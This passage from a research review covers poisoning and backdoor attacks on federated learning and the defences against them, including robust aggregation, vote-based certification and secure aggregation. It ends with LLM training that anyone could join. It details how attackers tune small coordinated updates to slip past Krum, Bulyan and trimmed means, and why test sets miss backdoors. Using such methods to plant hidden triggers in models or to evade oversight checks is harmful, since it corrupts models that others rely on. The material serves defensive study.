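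| Defence | Attackers needed, alone | With clean training | Backdoor accuracy with clean training | Main-task accuracy with clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | more than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | more than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | more than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |

Clean training without a filter also failed against one attacker. In three cases, the combination was therefore much stronger than its parts, but adding clean training to median of means did not raise the number of attackers needed to defeat it. The choice of defences to combine evidently matters, and the theory doesn't predict how many attackers it takes to defeat a given combination.

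Fenaux and colleagues call the three best combinations undefeated, which seems to mean that backdoor accuracy stayed below 50%. With Multi-Metrics, more than a third of trigger inputs still produced the attacker's label. Main-task accuracy was also about 5 to 10 points lower than the 84.6% of an undefended model under attack. The three combinations also resisted attacks on non-IID data and on MNIST, but they were tested only against attacks that the researchers had designed or selected. These results don't certify any individual prediction, and a better attack could still succeed.

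The method also requires the server to hold clean examples. In the experiments, these made up 4% of the training data, slightly less than one client held. Hu and colleagues object to a similar requirement in FLTrust because federated learning exists to keep such data away from the server.

Rare inputs may also make a backdoor harder to remove. In the two-parameter example, clean examples with z = 0 never change v, so training on them never removes the backdoor, however small v is. Real networks share parameters between tasks, so clean training has some effect on the backdoor even without trigger examples. But distance alone doesn't determine how easily the server can remove a backdoor, because two changes of the same length can affect the clean examples by different amounts.

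## How the attacker's goal changes detection, measurement and guarantees

An attacker who wants to ruin a model and one who wants to plant a backdoor can use the same clients and send updates of the same size. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) uses one method for both goals against the same aggregation rules, so its results can be used to compare how much each attack harms the model and how easily a server could notice it.

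### Hiding inside the honest variation

Robust rules assume that a harmful update looks different from honest ones, but honest updates also differ from each other. Baruch and colleagues measure this variation for each parameter j by the mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j of the honest values. Every malicious client then sends

μ_j + z·σ_j

for every parameter, where z is a small number. An honest client's value is often this far from the mean too. Unlike honest errors, these shifts point the same way in every round, so they don't cancel.

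The attacker can estimate μ_j and σ_j without seeing the honest updates by first training its own clients honestly and using their results. On IID data, a dozen clients are a fair sample of the rest.

To choose z, Baruch and colleagues ask how far the malicious value can be from the mean and still be the median. The attackers need some honest clients whose values are even more extreme than theirs, so that the two groups together form a majority. With m clients, f of them malicious, the number of honest clients needed is

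s = ⌊m/2 + 1⌋ − f

where the brackets mean rounding down. For m = 50 and f = 24, s is 2. Two of 50 clients is 4%, and 4% of a bell curve lies more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so Baruch and colleagues set z to 1.75. This is a little optimistic, because the two clients have to come from the 26 honest ones. Dividing by 26 instead of 50 gives z = 1.43.

The attack is the opposite of the one in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, which put a large error into a single parameter. Bulyan, the defence proposed there, limits the error in any one parameter to order 1/√d for a model with d parameters. But if the total length of the noise is fixed, the normal noise in each parameter is also of order 1/√d. The limit therefore does not rule out an error as large as the normal noise in every parameter at once.

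Krum is vulnerable for a similar reason. If the noise in different parameters is independent, the squared distance between two honest updates is about 2dσ². A malicious update with z = 1 is equally far from the honest ones, but its distance from the other malicious updates is zero. With 51 clients, ten of them malicious, Krum adds up each update's 39 smallest squared distances. The total is about 78dσ² for an honest update and 60dσ² for a malicious one, so Krum picks a malicious one.

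### The untargeted result

In the main untargeted test, about 20% of 51 clients were malicious and shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. The model, a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, reached 59.6% accuracy with plain averaging and no attack. Baruch and colleagues report that the attack reduced accuracy by 28% under averaging, 45% under a trimmed mean, 52% under Bulyan and 66% under Krum. These must be relative drops, since 59.6% accuracy can't fall by 66 percentage points.

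The table converts them into accuracies. It also gives a calculated estimate of how far ten attackers among 51 clients can move a parameter under each rule. The estimate assumes that honest values follow a bell curve and that Bulyan's first step keeps all ten malicious updates. The trimmed mean here is the version that averages the m − 2f values closest to the median.

| Rule | Shift in each parameter (calculated) | Reported drop | Resulting accuracy |
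|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.2σ | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.5σ | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 0.8σ | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 1.0σ | 66% | 20% |

The order of the calculated shifts matches the order of the measured damage. Another test by Baruch and colleagues supports this explanation. When they shifted every client's parameters by one standard deviation and averaged them, accuracy fell to 20.9%, almost the same as under Krum. The two cases are equivalent if Krum picks a malicious update in every round.

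Averaging did best because the honest updates dilute the malicious ones, as in Zhang and Ye's tests. The trimmed mean discards honest values at the far end and keeps the malicious ones, which lie closer to the middle. Bulyan discards even more honest values, and Krum keeps only one update. With just 5% of clients malicious, accuracy under Krum dropped by a third.

### The backdoor result

For the backdoor, Baruch and colleagues used 12 malicious clients among 51 and a smaller limit of z = 0.2. The attacker starts from the mean of its own clients' parameters and trains a model to minimise

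α·ℓ_backdoor + (1 − α)·Σ_j ((w_j − μ_j)/(z·σ_j))²

The first term is the loss on trigger images with the attacker's label. The second penalises a parameter's distance from the mean, relative to that parameter's normal variation. The weight α was also 0.2. After training, the attacker clips any value still outside μ_j ± z·σ_j to the nearest edge of that range, and all its clients send the result.

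The trigger was a bright five-by-five-pixel square in the top left corner, and the attacker wanted the model to give every image with it the first label. The table shows each model's highest accuracy on ordinary images and how often it gave trigger images the attacker's label.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, backdoor | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, no attack | 59.6% | – | 96.1% | – |
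| Plain average | 59.1% | 7.3% | 96.0% | 36.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 55.6% | 80.7% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Krum | 52.5% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 100% |
| Bulyan | 51.9% | 84.3% | 95.3% | 99.9% |

Under Krum, the untargeted attack lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by about 39 points, while the backdoor lowered it by about 7 and worked on 95% of trigger images. Some of those 7 points may not come from the attack, because the 59.6% baseline is for averaging and Krum can lose accuracy even when every client is honest. On MNIST, a backdoor that worked every time reduced accuracy by less than one point.

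Averaging again did best. Twelve clients that each shift a parameter by at most 0.2σ move the average by less than 0.05σ. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor accuracy was 7.3%, no higher than expected from a model without a backdoor, since each class contains about a tenth of the images.

### Why this does not make averaging safe

Baruch and colleagues designed the small shifts to get past rules that reject outliers. An attacker who expects plain averaging can send larger shifts. On MNIST, when Baruch and colleagues raised z to 1 and α to 0.5, the backdoor worked on 100% of trigger images under averaging, and accuracy on ordinary images was still 95.6%. They also report that backdoors changing the label of a single image worked more than 95% of the time, and they make no exception for averaging.

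An attacker who doesn't know whether the server uses a plain average or a robust rule can prepare for both. One of its clients sends a very long vector, which ruins an average, and the others send small shifts. A robust rule discards the long vector but may still accept the shifts.

In the 2019 experiments, the best rule depended on the attack, so the results can't be used to rank the rules by safety. The attacker can also choose its attack after the server has chosen its rule. The tests used small models and IID data, with up to a quarter of the clients malicious.

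### What a test set can show

The two attacks differ most in what the server can measure afterwards. Baruch and colleagues call attacks on convergence less interesting because the server will detect the poor accuracy and respond, for instance by blocking groups of clients in turn to find which ones cause it. This requires an expected accuracy to compare against, which may not exist for a new task. They think that even the drops in accuracy caused by their CIFAR-10 backdoors would probably not look suspicious. Tests by Fang and colleagues showed that an untargeted attack can also look like ordinary slow training.

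A test set can't reveal a backdoor if none of its images contains the trigger. If some do, the backdoor can lower accuracy by at most their share of the test set. For example, if 0.1% of the images contain the trigger and the model gets all of them wrong, accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. In a test set of 10,000 images, that is ten images, and a model with 95% accuracy already gets about 500 wrong without a backdoor.

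Chance alone can change a model's measured accuracy more than some attacks do. For a model with 95% accuracy, the standard error on 10,000 test images is about 0.22 points. The server would need about 190,000 images to reduce the error to 0.05 points, and would still need to know how accurate the model would have been without the attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues make the more general point that the usual measures show how well a model has learned its main task but not what else it has learned.

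Backdoor accuracy measures the attack, but only someone who knows the trigger can calculate it. Researchers know the trigger because they chose it. A server could try to find it by searching the finished model with a tool such as Neural Cleanse, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that this tool works only for pixel patterns added to images, in classifiers with few classes. Their word-prediction model chooses from 50,000 words, and its triggers are ordinary sentences.

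Published backdoor accuracies are also not always comparable. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested a pixel pattern meant to make the model label every image as a bird, a failed attack still scored 10%, because a tenth of the images were birds. Other researchers leave out images that already belong to the attacker's class, so a failed attack scores close to zero.

### Convergence and integrity

A convergence theorem, like testing, may fail to rule out a backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that Byzantine-tolerant rules aim to ensure convergence but not integrity. Integrity here means that the attacker has not changed what the model does on particular inputs. A backdoor is harder to exclude than convergence to a poor model, because a model with a backdoor can be good by every average measure.

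A model with a full backdoor can satisfy the guarantee for robust rules. In the two-parameter model from the previous section, the attacker creates the backdoor by raising v to 10. The gradient of the honest clients' loss is ρ·v, where ρ is the share of honest examples with the trigger. If ρ is 0.1%, the gradient is 0.01 and its square is 0.0001. The guarantee allows a squared gradient of up to 4κG² however long training lasts, where κ describes the rule and G² the spread of honest gradients. For ten attackers among 100 clients, κ is at least 0.125, so the backdoored model satisfies the guarantee whenever G² is at least 0.0002. In the first section's example with four data points, the spread was 1, which is 5,000 times as large.

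A theorem that limits the distance between the trained model and the best one limits v directly, but that limit depends on ρ, which measures how strongly honest data pull v back to zero. If the attackers can keep an error of 0.01 in the aggregated gradient for v, the model settles at v = 0.01/ρ.

| Share of honest examples with the trigger | Where v settles |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 10 |
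| None | It keeps growing |

In the last row, the honest loss doesn't depend on v. A model with v = 10 then has the same honest loss as one with v = 0, so even a proof that training finds the lowest possible loss would not rule out the backdoor.

### Voting among separately trained models

A guarantee for single inputs needs a different design. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FLCert*, point out that robust rules can limit how far an attacker moves the parameters, but that this doesn't guarantee the label of any given input. Their method limits how many models an attacker can touch:

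1. The server divides the K clients into N separate groups.
2. Each group trains its own model, using FedAvg or any other method.
3. To classify an input, the server runs all N models and takes the label with the most votes.

Each malicious client belongs to only one group, so f malicious clients can control at most f of the N votes. Let V_1 be the number of votes for the winning label when all clients are honest, and V_2 the number for the runner-up. In the worst case, every malicious client is in a different group and moves that group's vote from the winner to the runner-up. Each such move narrows the gap by two, so the winner can't change as long as

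f ≤ (V_1 − V_2 − t)/2

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would lose. Suppose that 14 of 20 models label an image as a cat and four label it as a dog. The gap is ten, so the label is safe against five malicious clients if the cat wins ties, and against four if the dog does.

The proof holds whatever the attackers do within their groups. It applies equally to images with and without a trigger, and no one has to know the trigger. The same argument works in reverse for votes that the server observes after an attack. If the gap is still large enough, honest training would have produced the same winner. Cao and colleagues prove that the guarantee cannot cover more malicious clients without assumptions about the training method.

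Certified accuracy measures this guarantee. For a given f, it is the share of test inputs that the models label correctly by a margin large enough to withstand f malicious clients. No attack by f clients can push accuracy below this share. On MNIST, with 1,000 clients in 500 groups, Cao and colleagues certified 81% accuracy against 100 malicious clients, so the correct label led by at least 200 votes on each certified image.

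*Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021) presents an earlier version of the idea, in which models are trained on random groups of clients that can overlap. With 100 clients and groups of ten, there are about 17 trillion possible groups, so the server samples some of them and the guarantee holds only with high probability. Overlap also allows one malicious client to affect several models. With seven malicious clients, 53% of all possible groups would contain at least one, so no input could be safe against them.

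Some other certificates are narrower. According to Cao and colleagues, CRFL's certificate covers only one backdoor attack, in which all malicious clients scale up their updates in the same round, and it holds only if they change their training data by a limited amount. Nothing prevents a malicious client from exceeding that limit.

### What the votes cost

The guarantee requires an honest server and a limit on how many clients are ever malicious during training. This is stricter than the limit for robust rules, which applies to each round separately. Attackers must also be unable to choose their own groups or change which clients are in other groups. Cao and colleagues assign each client to a group by hashing a user ID that the client can't change after registration. They also fix the random seeds, so that a group without malicious clients trains exactly the same model whether or not other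 groups are attacked.

Even a unanimous vote can withstand only about half as many malicious clients as there are groups. In a system with a million clients and 1,000 groups, this is 500 clients, or 0.05%. To tolerate 1% of a million, the server would need at least 20,000 groups of 50 clients, and would have to run 20,000 models for every prediction. More groups also mean less training data for each model. If every client were its own group, the system could tolerate nearly half of them being malicious, but each model would be trained on only one client's data.

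Each client trains in only one group, and Cao and colleagues show that the work per client is the same as for a single model if the server sets the number of rounds accordingly. But the server has to manage N training runs instead of one, and whoever makes the predictions has to store all N models.

A certified label may still be wrong, because the certificate guarantees only that the attackers have not changed it. Unusual inputs are also likely to have small margins, since the separate models have seen few examples of them and may disagree. Edge-case attacks target such inputs, which could therefore be among the hardest to certify.

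### Choosing the groups on non-IID data

Random groups work badly when clients' data differ strongly, because some groups may contain no examples of a class. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) tries to make every group as varied as possible. The server first collects one round of updates and clusters clients whose updates are similar, since they probably have similar data. It then builds each group by taking one client from every cluster. The groups train with SCAFFOLD, which corrects for client drift.

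The CARVY-FL experiment used 100 simulated clients of five types. Each client had 50 MNIST images, and each type had only two of the ten digits. CARVY-FL made 20 groups of five clients, one of each type. With no malicious clients, it reached 90.2% accuracy, compared with 89.7% for FLCert's random groups. Grouping similar clients together gave only 26.7%, because a model trained only on zeros and ones can't recognise a two.

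Varied groups have an advantage when some clients are malicious. The table gives the largest number of malicious clients at which certified accuracy stayed above each level.

| Certified accuracy above | CARVY-FL | FLCert (random groups) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 2 |
| 60% | 9 | 3 |
| 40% | 9 | 4 |
| 20% | 9 | 5 |

Nine is close to the maximum for 20 groups. A single shared model has only one vote, and its certified accuracy fell to almost zero with one malicious client.

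Nakada and colleagues also tested an actual attack that combined a backdoor with model replacement. With eight malicious clients, CARVY-FL reduced the attack's success rate by about 50% on MNIST and 40% on Fashion-MNIST compared with random groups. With ten or eleven, it sometimes did worse than random groups. They had placed each attacker in a different CARVY-FL group, so ten attackers controlled half the votes, whereas random assignment spread ten attackers across 8.7 groups on average.

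The groups depend on what clients send, and Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could falsify its first update to influence which group the server puts it in. This could also change which honest clients train together, but the proof requires groups without malicious clients to stay the same. The certified figures are therefore guaranteed only if attackers can't affect the grouping. Nakada and colleagues also assumed that every client takes part in every round, and tested only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images the same size as MNIST's.

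### Goals that fit neither description

The dictator client of Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri replaces the shared model with the one it would have trained alone, which is a different goal from making the model useless or giving it a hidden exception. In their MNIST test, each of five clients had two of the ten digits. With honest training, accuracy on the clients' data ranged from 66% to 96%. When the first client became a dictator, accuracy was 99.6% on its own digits and 0% on the other clients' digits.

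Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri say that such an attack need not reduce overall accuracy, but here it did. On a test set with equal numbers of all ten digits, average accuracy would fall from about 79% to 20%, so a server would notice. The server might not notice if the clients had IID data, because the dictator's model would then work for everyone and would only have learned from fewer examples. To recognise the attack on non-IID data, the server has to measure accuracy separately for each client's kind of data, because the average alone doesn't distinguish it from an attack meant only to lower accuracy.

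A dictator's motive can be bias, but Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri also mention payment. If a system rewards clients according to how much they improve the model, a dictator can increase its own share by removing the others' contributions. Several dictators can cooperate by sharing their gradients, and one of them can later betray the rest. If all the clients try to be dictators independently, each one cancels the sum of the others' gradients, and together they cancel far too much. With five clients and a small step size, the model ends the second round on the wrong side of its starting point, about twice as far away as the first step took it, and the loss keeps growing.

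The table compares the three goals. Robust aggregation limits a dictator in the same way it limits a saboteur, because a model that ignores the honest clients has a high loss on their data. Under voting, a dictator can take over only its own group's model.

| | Untargeted attack | Backdoor | Erasing others' contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | High loss on inputs in general | A chosen output on chosen inputs | The model one client would have trained alone |
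| Visibility in tests | Visible if the server knows what accuracy to expect | Hidden unless the tests include the trigger | Visible if the tests cover every client's kind of data |
| Duration of the attack | Usually most of training | Sometimes one round | Every round |
| Measure | Loss of accuracy | Main-task and backdoor accuracy | Accuracy on each client's data |
| Guarantee from robust aggregation | A limit on the honest clients' average loss or gradient | None for a single input | A limit on the honest clients' average loss or gradient |
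| Guarantee from voting | A minimum accuracy | An unchanged label wherever the margin is large enough | A minimum accuracy |

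## Which assumptions hold in real systems

Robust rules and voting both need a limit on the number of malicious clients, and robust rules also need a server that can compare individual updates. Who may join a real system largely determines whether it meets these conditions. A keyboard app trains on the phones of people its operator has never met, while hospitals that train a model together know one another and have signed a contract. Some recent language models were trained by strangers who joined over the internet and were paid for their updates.

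### Phones and masked sums

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, put the number of clients in phone systems at between a thousand and ten billion. The server selects a small fraction of them each round, at most about 5,000, and a typical client holds 50 to 1,000 examples. Plain averaging was the only aggregation rule they knew of in deployed applications.

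When the clients are phones, the server may not see individual updates. An update can reveal information about the data it was computed from, so some systems use secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates. Google has adopted it on Android phones, according to *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2020).

The usual protocol hides each update behind random numbers that cancel in the sum. Suppose clients 1, 2 and 3 have the updates 4, 7 and 2, and all arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the last two digits count. Each pair of clients secretly agrees on a random mask: 35 for clients 1 and 2, 81 for clients 1 and 3, and 52 for clients 2 and 3. In each pair, the lower-numbered client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

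| Client | Update | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +35 + 81 | 20 |
| 2 | 7 | −35 + 52 | 24 |
| 3 | 2 | −81 − 52 | 69 |

The messages add up to 113, which modulo 100 is 13, the sum of the three updates. *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) explains that each message on its own is indistinguishable from a random number.

If client 3 loses its connection before it sends anything, the other two messages add up to 44 and still contain its masks, 81 and 52. The clients prepare for this by giving one another shares of their secrets. The server collects enough shares to reconstruct client 3's masks, subtracts them and gets 11, the sum of the remaining updates. But if client 3 was only slow and its message, 69, arrives afterwards, the server could unmask the update. Each client therefore adds a second, private mask. In *Practical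 Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), the server may ask for shares of either a client's pairwise masks or its private mask, and honest clients never reveal both. More than half of the clients have to stay until the end.

The protocol less than doubles communication and still works if a third of the clients drop out partway through. However, every pair of clients has to agree on a mask, so the number of agreements grows with the square of the number of clients. *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies reconstructing masks after clients drop out as a major bottleneck in large systems.

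The same masks also protect an attacker. If client 3 sends 50 instead of 2, its message becomes 17 and the sum becomes 61. The median of the unmasked updates would be 7, but the server has only the messages 20, 24 and 17, whose median is meaningless. It can't compute distances for Krum or lengths for norm clipping, and it can't identify the responsible client afterwards. It could ask clients to clip their own updates, but a malicious client would ignore the request. *SAFELearning* (2021) notes that hiding the updates this way lets an attacker submit any erroneous parameters.

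### Checking updates the server cannot see

One solution, used in *RoFL* (2021), is to keep the sum but require each client to attach a zero-knowledge proof that its update's length is within a bound. The proof reveals nothing else about the update. Producing the proofs takes a client up to about ten times as much computation as training.

To save work, the server can check a random selection of parameters. *RoFL* assumes that a successful attack has to exceed the bound in at least 0.5% of parameters, and accepts a one in 100 million chance of missing it. Checking about 3,700 randomly chosen parameters is then enough, however large the model is. But if an attacker puts a large error into just one parameter out of a million, as in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, a check of 3,700 parameters would find it less than 0.4% of the time.

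A failed proof can also delay training. *Armadillo* (2025) describes an earlier protocol, ACORN-detect, in which the server can detect a cheating client but may then be unable to obtain a sum. A proof of length also doesn't rule out the small, coordinated shifts described in *A Little Is Enough*.

To run a rule such as MultiKrum, the server needs the distances between updates. He et al. compute them with two servers. A client with the update 7 splits it at random into 61 and 46, which add up to 7 modulo 100, and sends one part to each server. Another client splits its update, 4, into 90 and 14. The first server subtracts its parts and gets 71, and the second gets 32. These add up to 3 modulo 100, the difference between the updates. The servers then jointly compute the square of this difference from their parts. The second server learns the result, 9, but neither server learns the 7 or the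 4. The second server applies the robust rule to the distances, and the first receives only the final aggregate.

The encryption does not change the result, and He et al. report an overhead of less than a factor of two. The two servers must follow the protocol and not collude. *PRECAD* (2021) also uses two servers, to check that clients have clipped their updates. An operator who ran both servers could recover every update, so different parties must run them.

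With only one server, the clients have to hold the shares, which takes much more communication. *ByzSecAgg* (Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and Caire, 2023) compares its protocol with an older one, BREA. The table applies the paper's formulas to 100 clients and a model with a million parameters, allowing for ten dropouts, ten colluding clients and ten Byzantine ones. Without any protection, a client would send one million numbers.

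| | BREA | ByzSecAgg |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers each client sends | 100 million | 8 million |
| Numbers the server sends or receives | 31 million | 2.6 million |
| Size of all commitments, which prevent clients from changing their shares | 1 billion | 11,300 |

The saving is large, but part of the data each client sends still grows with the square of the number of clients. With 5,000 clients in a round, that part alone would be over 37 million numbers per client. Protocols of this kind therefore suit dozens of clients better than thousands of phones. The server in ByzSecAgg also learns the distances between updates.

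Another approach is to put clients into random groups, use secure aggregation within each group and apply a robust rule to the group sums. Suppose ten of 100 clients are malicious. With ten groups of ten, an average of 6.7 groups contain an attacker, so most of the sums are unreliable. With 50 groups of two, the average is only about 9.5 groups, but each honest update is then hidden by only one other update. Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues criticise earlier grouping schemes for this conflict between privacy and robustness.

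### How much damage a realistic attacker does

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that most research on untargeted attacks assumes the attacker controls far too many clients. Earlier papers put the share at 20% to 50%. For phones, Shejwalkar and colleagues consider at most 0.01% realistic if the attacker alters updates and 0.1% if it only poisons data. These limits are estimates based on surveys and discussions among specialists.

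The main argument against assuming that an attacker controls a large share of clients is cost. Google's keyboard app had about a billion installations, so a quarter of its clients would be 250 million phones. At an estimated $25 per phone, compromising even 0.01% of them, or 100,000 phones, would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also need engineers to break into the phones' software and keep up with changes to the app. With that much control, it could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. An insider at the app's developer might reach a larger share of clients, but could probably control the server too. These estimates assume that the operator can prevent mass registration of fake clients.

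They tested plain averaging on non-IID data: handwritten characters (FEMNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and shopping records (Purchase). The table gives the accuracies from their introduction.

| Data | Clients | Clients per round | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of clients | Altered updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
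| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The FEMNIST figures are uncertain because the results section gives a loss of about five points from poisoned data and two from altered updates, whereas the introduction gives two and ten, respectively. The last CIFAR-10 figure can't describe a fixed set of attackers, since 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client.

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that plain averaging is highly robust in practice, although they acknowledge that it takes only one update from their attacker, multiplied by a huge constant such as 10²⁰, to completely ruin the model. Averaging does well in their tests because attackers rarely take part. When 0.01% of clients are malicious and 50 clients participate in each round, an attacker appears about once in 200 rounds. They also record the highest accuracy at any point in the run, so a model that trains well for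 200 rounds and then collapses still gets a good result. This measure is fair only if the operator tests each new model and can return to an earlier one.

Larger rounds remove much of this protection. If the server draws 5,000 clients per round and 0.01% of all clients are still malicious, about 39% of rounds include at least one attacker. Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that drawing more clients per round strengthens this attack on averaging.

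Their evidence for simple defences is stronger. With norm clipping, MultiKrum or a trimmed mean, attacks at the realistic shares of malicious clients lowered accuracy by at most one point. In most settings, the drop stayed below one point even when 1% of clients were malicious. When 0.1% of clients altered their updates over 5,000 rounds, accuracy did not fall with MultiKrum or the trimmed mean, and fell by less than five points with clipping. Clipping needs only one pass over each update, while MultiKrum would have to compare 12.5 million pairs of updates in a round with 5,000 clients.

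Some aggregation rules also lowered accuracy when there was no attack. On non-IID CIFAR-10 data, Krum reached 46.9% accuracy and Bulyan 81.1%, compared with 86.6% for both averaging and clipping. For an operator who expects few attackers, such rules could therefore reduce accuracy more than an attack would.

A limit on the size of each client's data set was enough to defend against data poisoning. An honest client held about 20 examples in FEMNIST and 50 in CIFAR-10, while poisoned clients in the main tests held 20,000 and 50,000. The phone's software can enforce such a limit because an attacker who only poisons data doesn't control that software.

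### Replies with stronger attacks

Later papers have tried to show that the danger is greater. *BadSampler* (2024) agrees that earlier assumptions were unrealistic, and tries to attack a system while keeping every parameter within the ranges that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed. Other papers make the attack stronger but still assume many malicious clients. Most tests of XFED, for example, assume that 20% of clients are malicious.

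*Poisoning with A Pill* (2024) presents a method that helps existing attacks avoid detection. In its tests of phone-like systems, 10% of clients were malicious. The table gives the model's error rate.

| Attack | IID data, original attack | IID data, with the method | Non-IID data, original attack | Non-IID data, with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | – | 11.6% | – |
| Trim | 10.9% | 62.9% | 11.5% | 63.0% |
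| Krum | 11.1% | 14.0% | 12.0% | 12.8% |
| Min-Max | 12.7% | 16.7% | 14.3% | 32.7% |

The method turned an ineffective attack into a very damaging one in the first case, but added only a few points in others. This shows that a defence can look safe only because the attacks used to test it were weak. The result doesn't refute the argument about realistic shares, since 10% is a thousand times the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow for altered updates. The damage was also smaller than in tests where every client takes part in every round.

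Other evidence supports them on data poisoning. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) found a negligible loss of accuracy when up to 5% of clients had poisoned data. Even with 40% of clients affected, the loss was minor if each had poisoned only about a quarter of its examples.

The two sides could disagree less if they tested the same attacks, defences and shares of malicious clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues did this for the attacks known in 2021, and *SoK* (2025) is a more recent benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences. Designers of a common benchmark still have to choose how many clients there are, how many take part in each round and how to measure damage, and these choices accounted for much of the apparent robustness of averaging.

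The argument about severity also applies only to untargeted attacks. The word-prediction backdoor of Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed only 0.01% of clients, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. They acknowledge that simple data poisoning can introduce a backdoor despite advanced defences, although the same technique fails as an untargeted attack.

A small loss of accuracy from an untargeted attack can also matter. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that a drop from 85% to between 78% and 82% would give a competitor an advantage, and that the operator might never notice it. By that standard, the ten-point loss on FEMNIST is serious, so their experiments support clipping more than leaving the average unprotected.

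### A few hospitals or firms

When hospitals or banks train a model together, there are usually between two and 100 clients, and all of them take part in every round. This setting fits the theory of robust rules much better than training on phones does. The server knows who the clients are, can keep records of their behaviour and can use momentum without long gaps between reports. But the clients' data may differ strongly, and each client is a large share of the total. If one of five clients is dishonest, that is 20% of them, and no rule can have a κ below one-third.

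Most simulations of Byzantine attacks have 50 to 100 clients that all take part, but Shejwalkar and colleagues doubt that model poisoning would happen in such a setting. An outsider who wanted to alter a bank's updates would have to break into a professionally maintained system and remain there for much of the training. Ordinary data breaches don't usually last that long. A bank that altered its own updates dishonestly would be breaking a contract and might be committing a crime.

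The tests covered only data poisoning, with 50 institutions that each collect data from many people. A small share of these people, either spread across the institutions or concentrated in a few, supplied false data. Averaging alone prevented any noticeable damage in both cases because honest data greatly outnumbered false data. The tests did not include an institution that deliberately altered its own updates.

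A contract deters cheating only if the other parties can prove that it happened, which is difficult when honest updates also differ from one another. Partners who compete with one another, as in FedThief, also have a motive that a hacker lacks. So the claim that model poisoning is impractical among known partners is plausible when the attacker is an outsider, but much less certain when the attacker is one of the partners.

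The partners may also distrust whoever runs the server. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, allow for up to half of the clients to be malicious and for a server that may leave out updates or report a false result. Each client publishes a commitment, which fixes its update without revealing it, and sends the update itself to the server. The server then

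1. compares the direction of each update with that of the sum of all updates;
2. excludes those whose similarity is below a threshold;
3. takes a weighted average of the rest;
4. publishes a zero-knowledge proof that it did all this correctly.

Anyone can check the proof, but it doesn't reveal which clients the server excluded or how many, so an attacker can't use it to learn how close it came to the threshold. Lesaignoux and colleagues chose this rule because the sorting and comparisons in the median and Krum take a lot of computation to prove. At the scale they tested, producing and checking the proofs took minutes, and the average loss of accuracy under several poisoning attacks was below 4%.

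The proof shows only that the server applied the rule, which may have missed some attackers. The server also sees every update in plain form. Lesaignoux and colleagues did not address this privacy problem because combining privacy, robustness and verification was too much for one paper.

### Language models trained by strangers

Training a large language model normally requires thousands of processors with very fast connections. Machines training over the internet have to communicate less often. DiLoCo and its successors do this as FedAvg does, by taking many local steps per round. One successor, SparseLoCo, is FedAvg with equal weights when it uses no compression and a server step size of 1.

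*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes using SparseLoCo to train a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The paper compares this model with earlier runs that admitted only approved participants. Its comparison table also includes Templar-1B, from *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025).

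| Run | Parameters | Who may join | Local steps per round | Clients whose updates count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Approved participants | 100 | Up to 14 |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | Approved participants | 1 | – |
| Templar-1B | 1.2 billion | Anyone | 1 | 15 per round |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Anyone | 30 | Up to 20 per round |

Covenant-72B was open to anyone with enough hardware, and each client was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. At least 70 different clients contributed over the whole run. In each round, clients computed for 20 minutes and spent about 70 seconds exchanging heavily compressed updates.

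Both open runs used a system called Gauntlet to decide whose updates to include and how much to pay. It runs on Bittensor, a blockchain whose participants earn tokens. A machine called a validator measures how much an update Δ would lower the loss on a random sample of data:

score = ℓ(w) − ℓ(w − βΔ)

where β is a small step size. In the one-parameter example with w = 1 and β = 0.1, the honest gradient of −3 gets a score of about 0.79. The reversed gradient, +3, gets −1.01. Since scores vary a great deal from round to round, the validator uses them only to rank the clients and combines the rankings over time. In the Templar-1B run, it evaluated five clients in this way per round.

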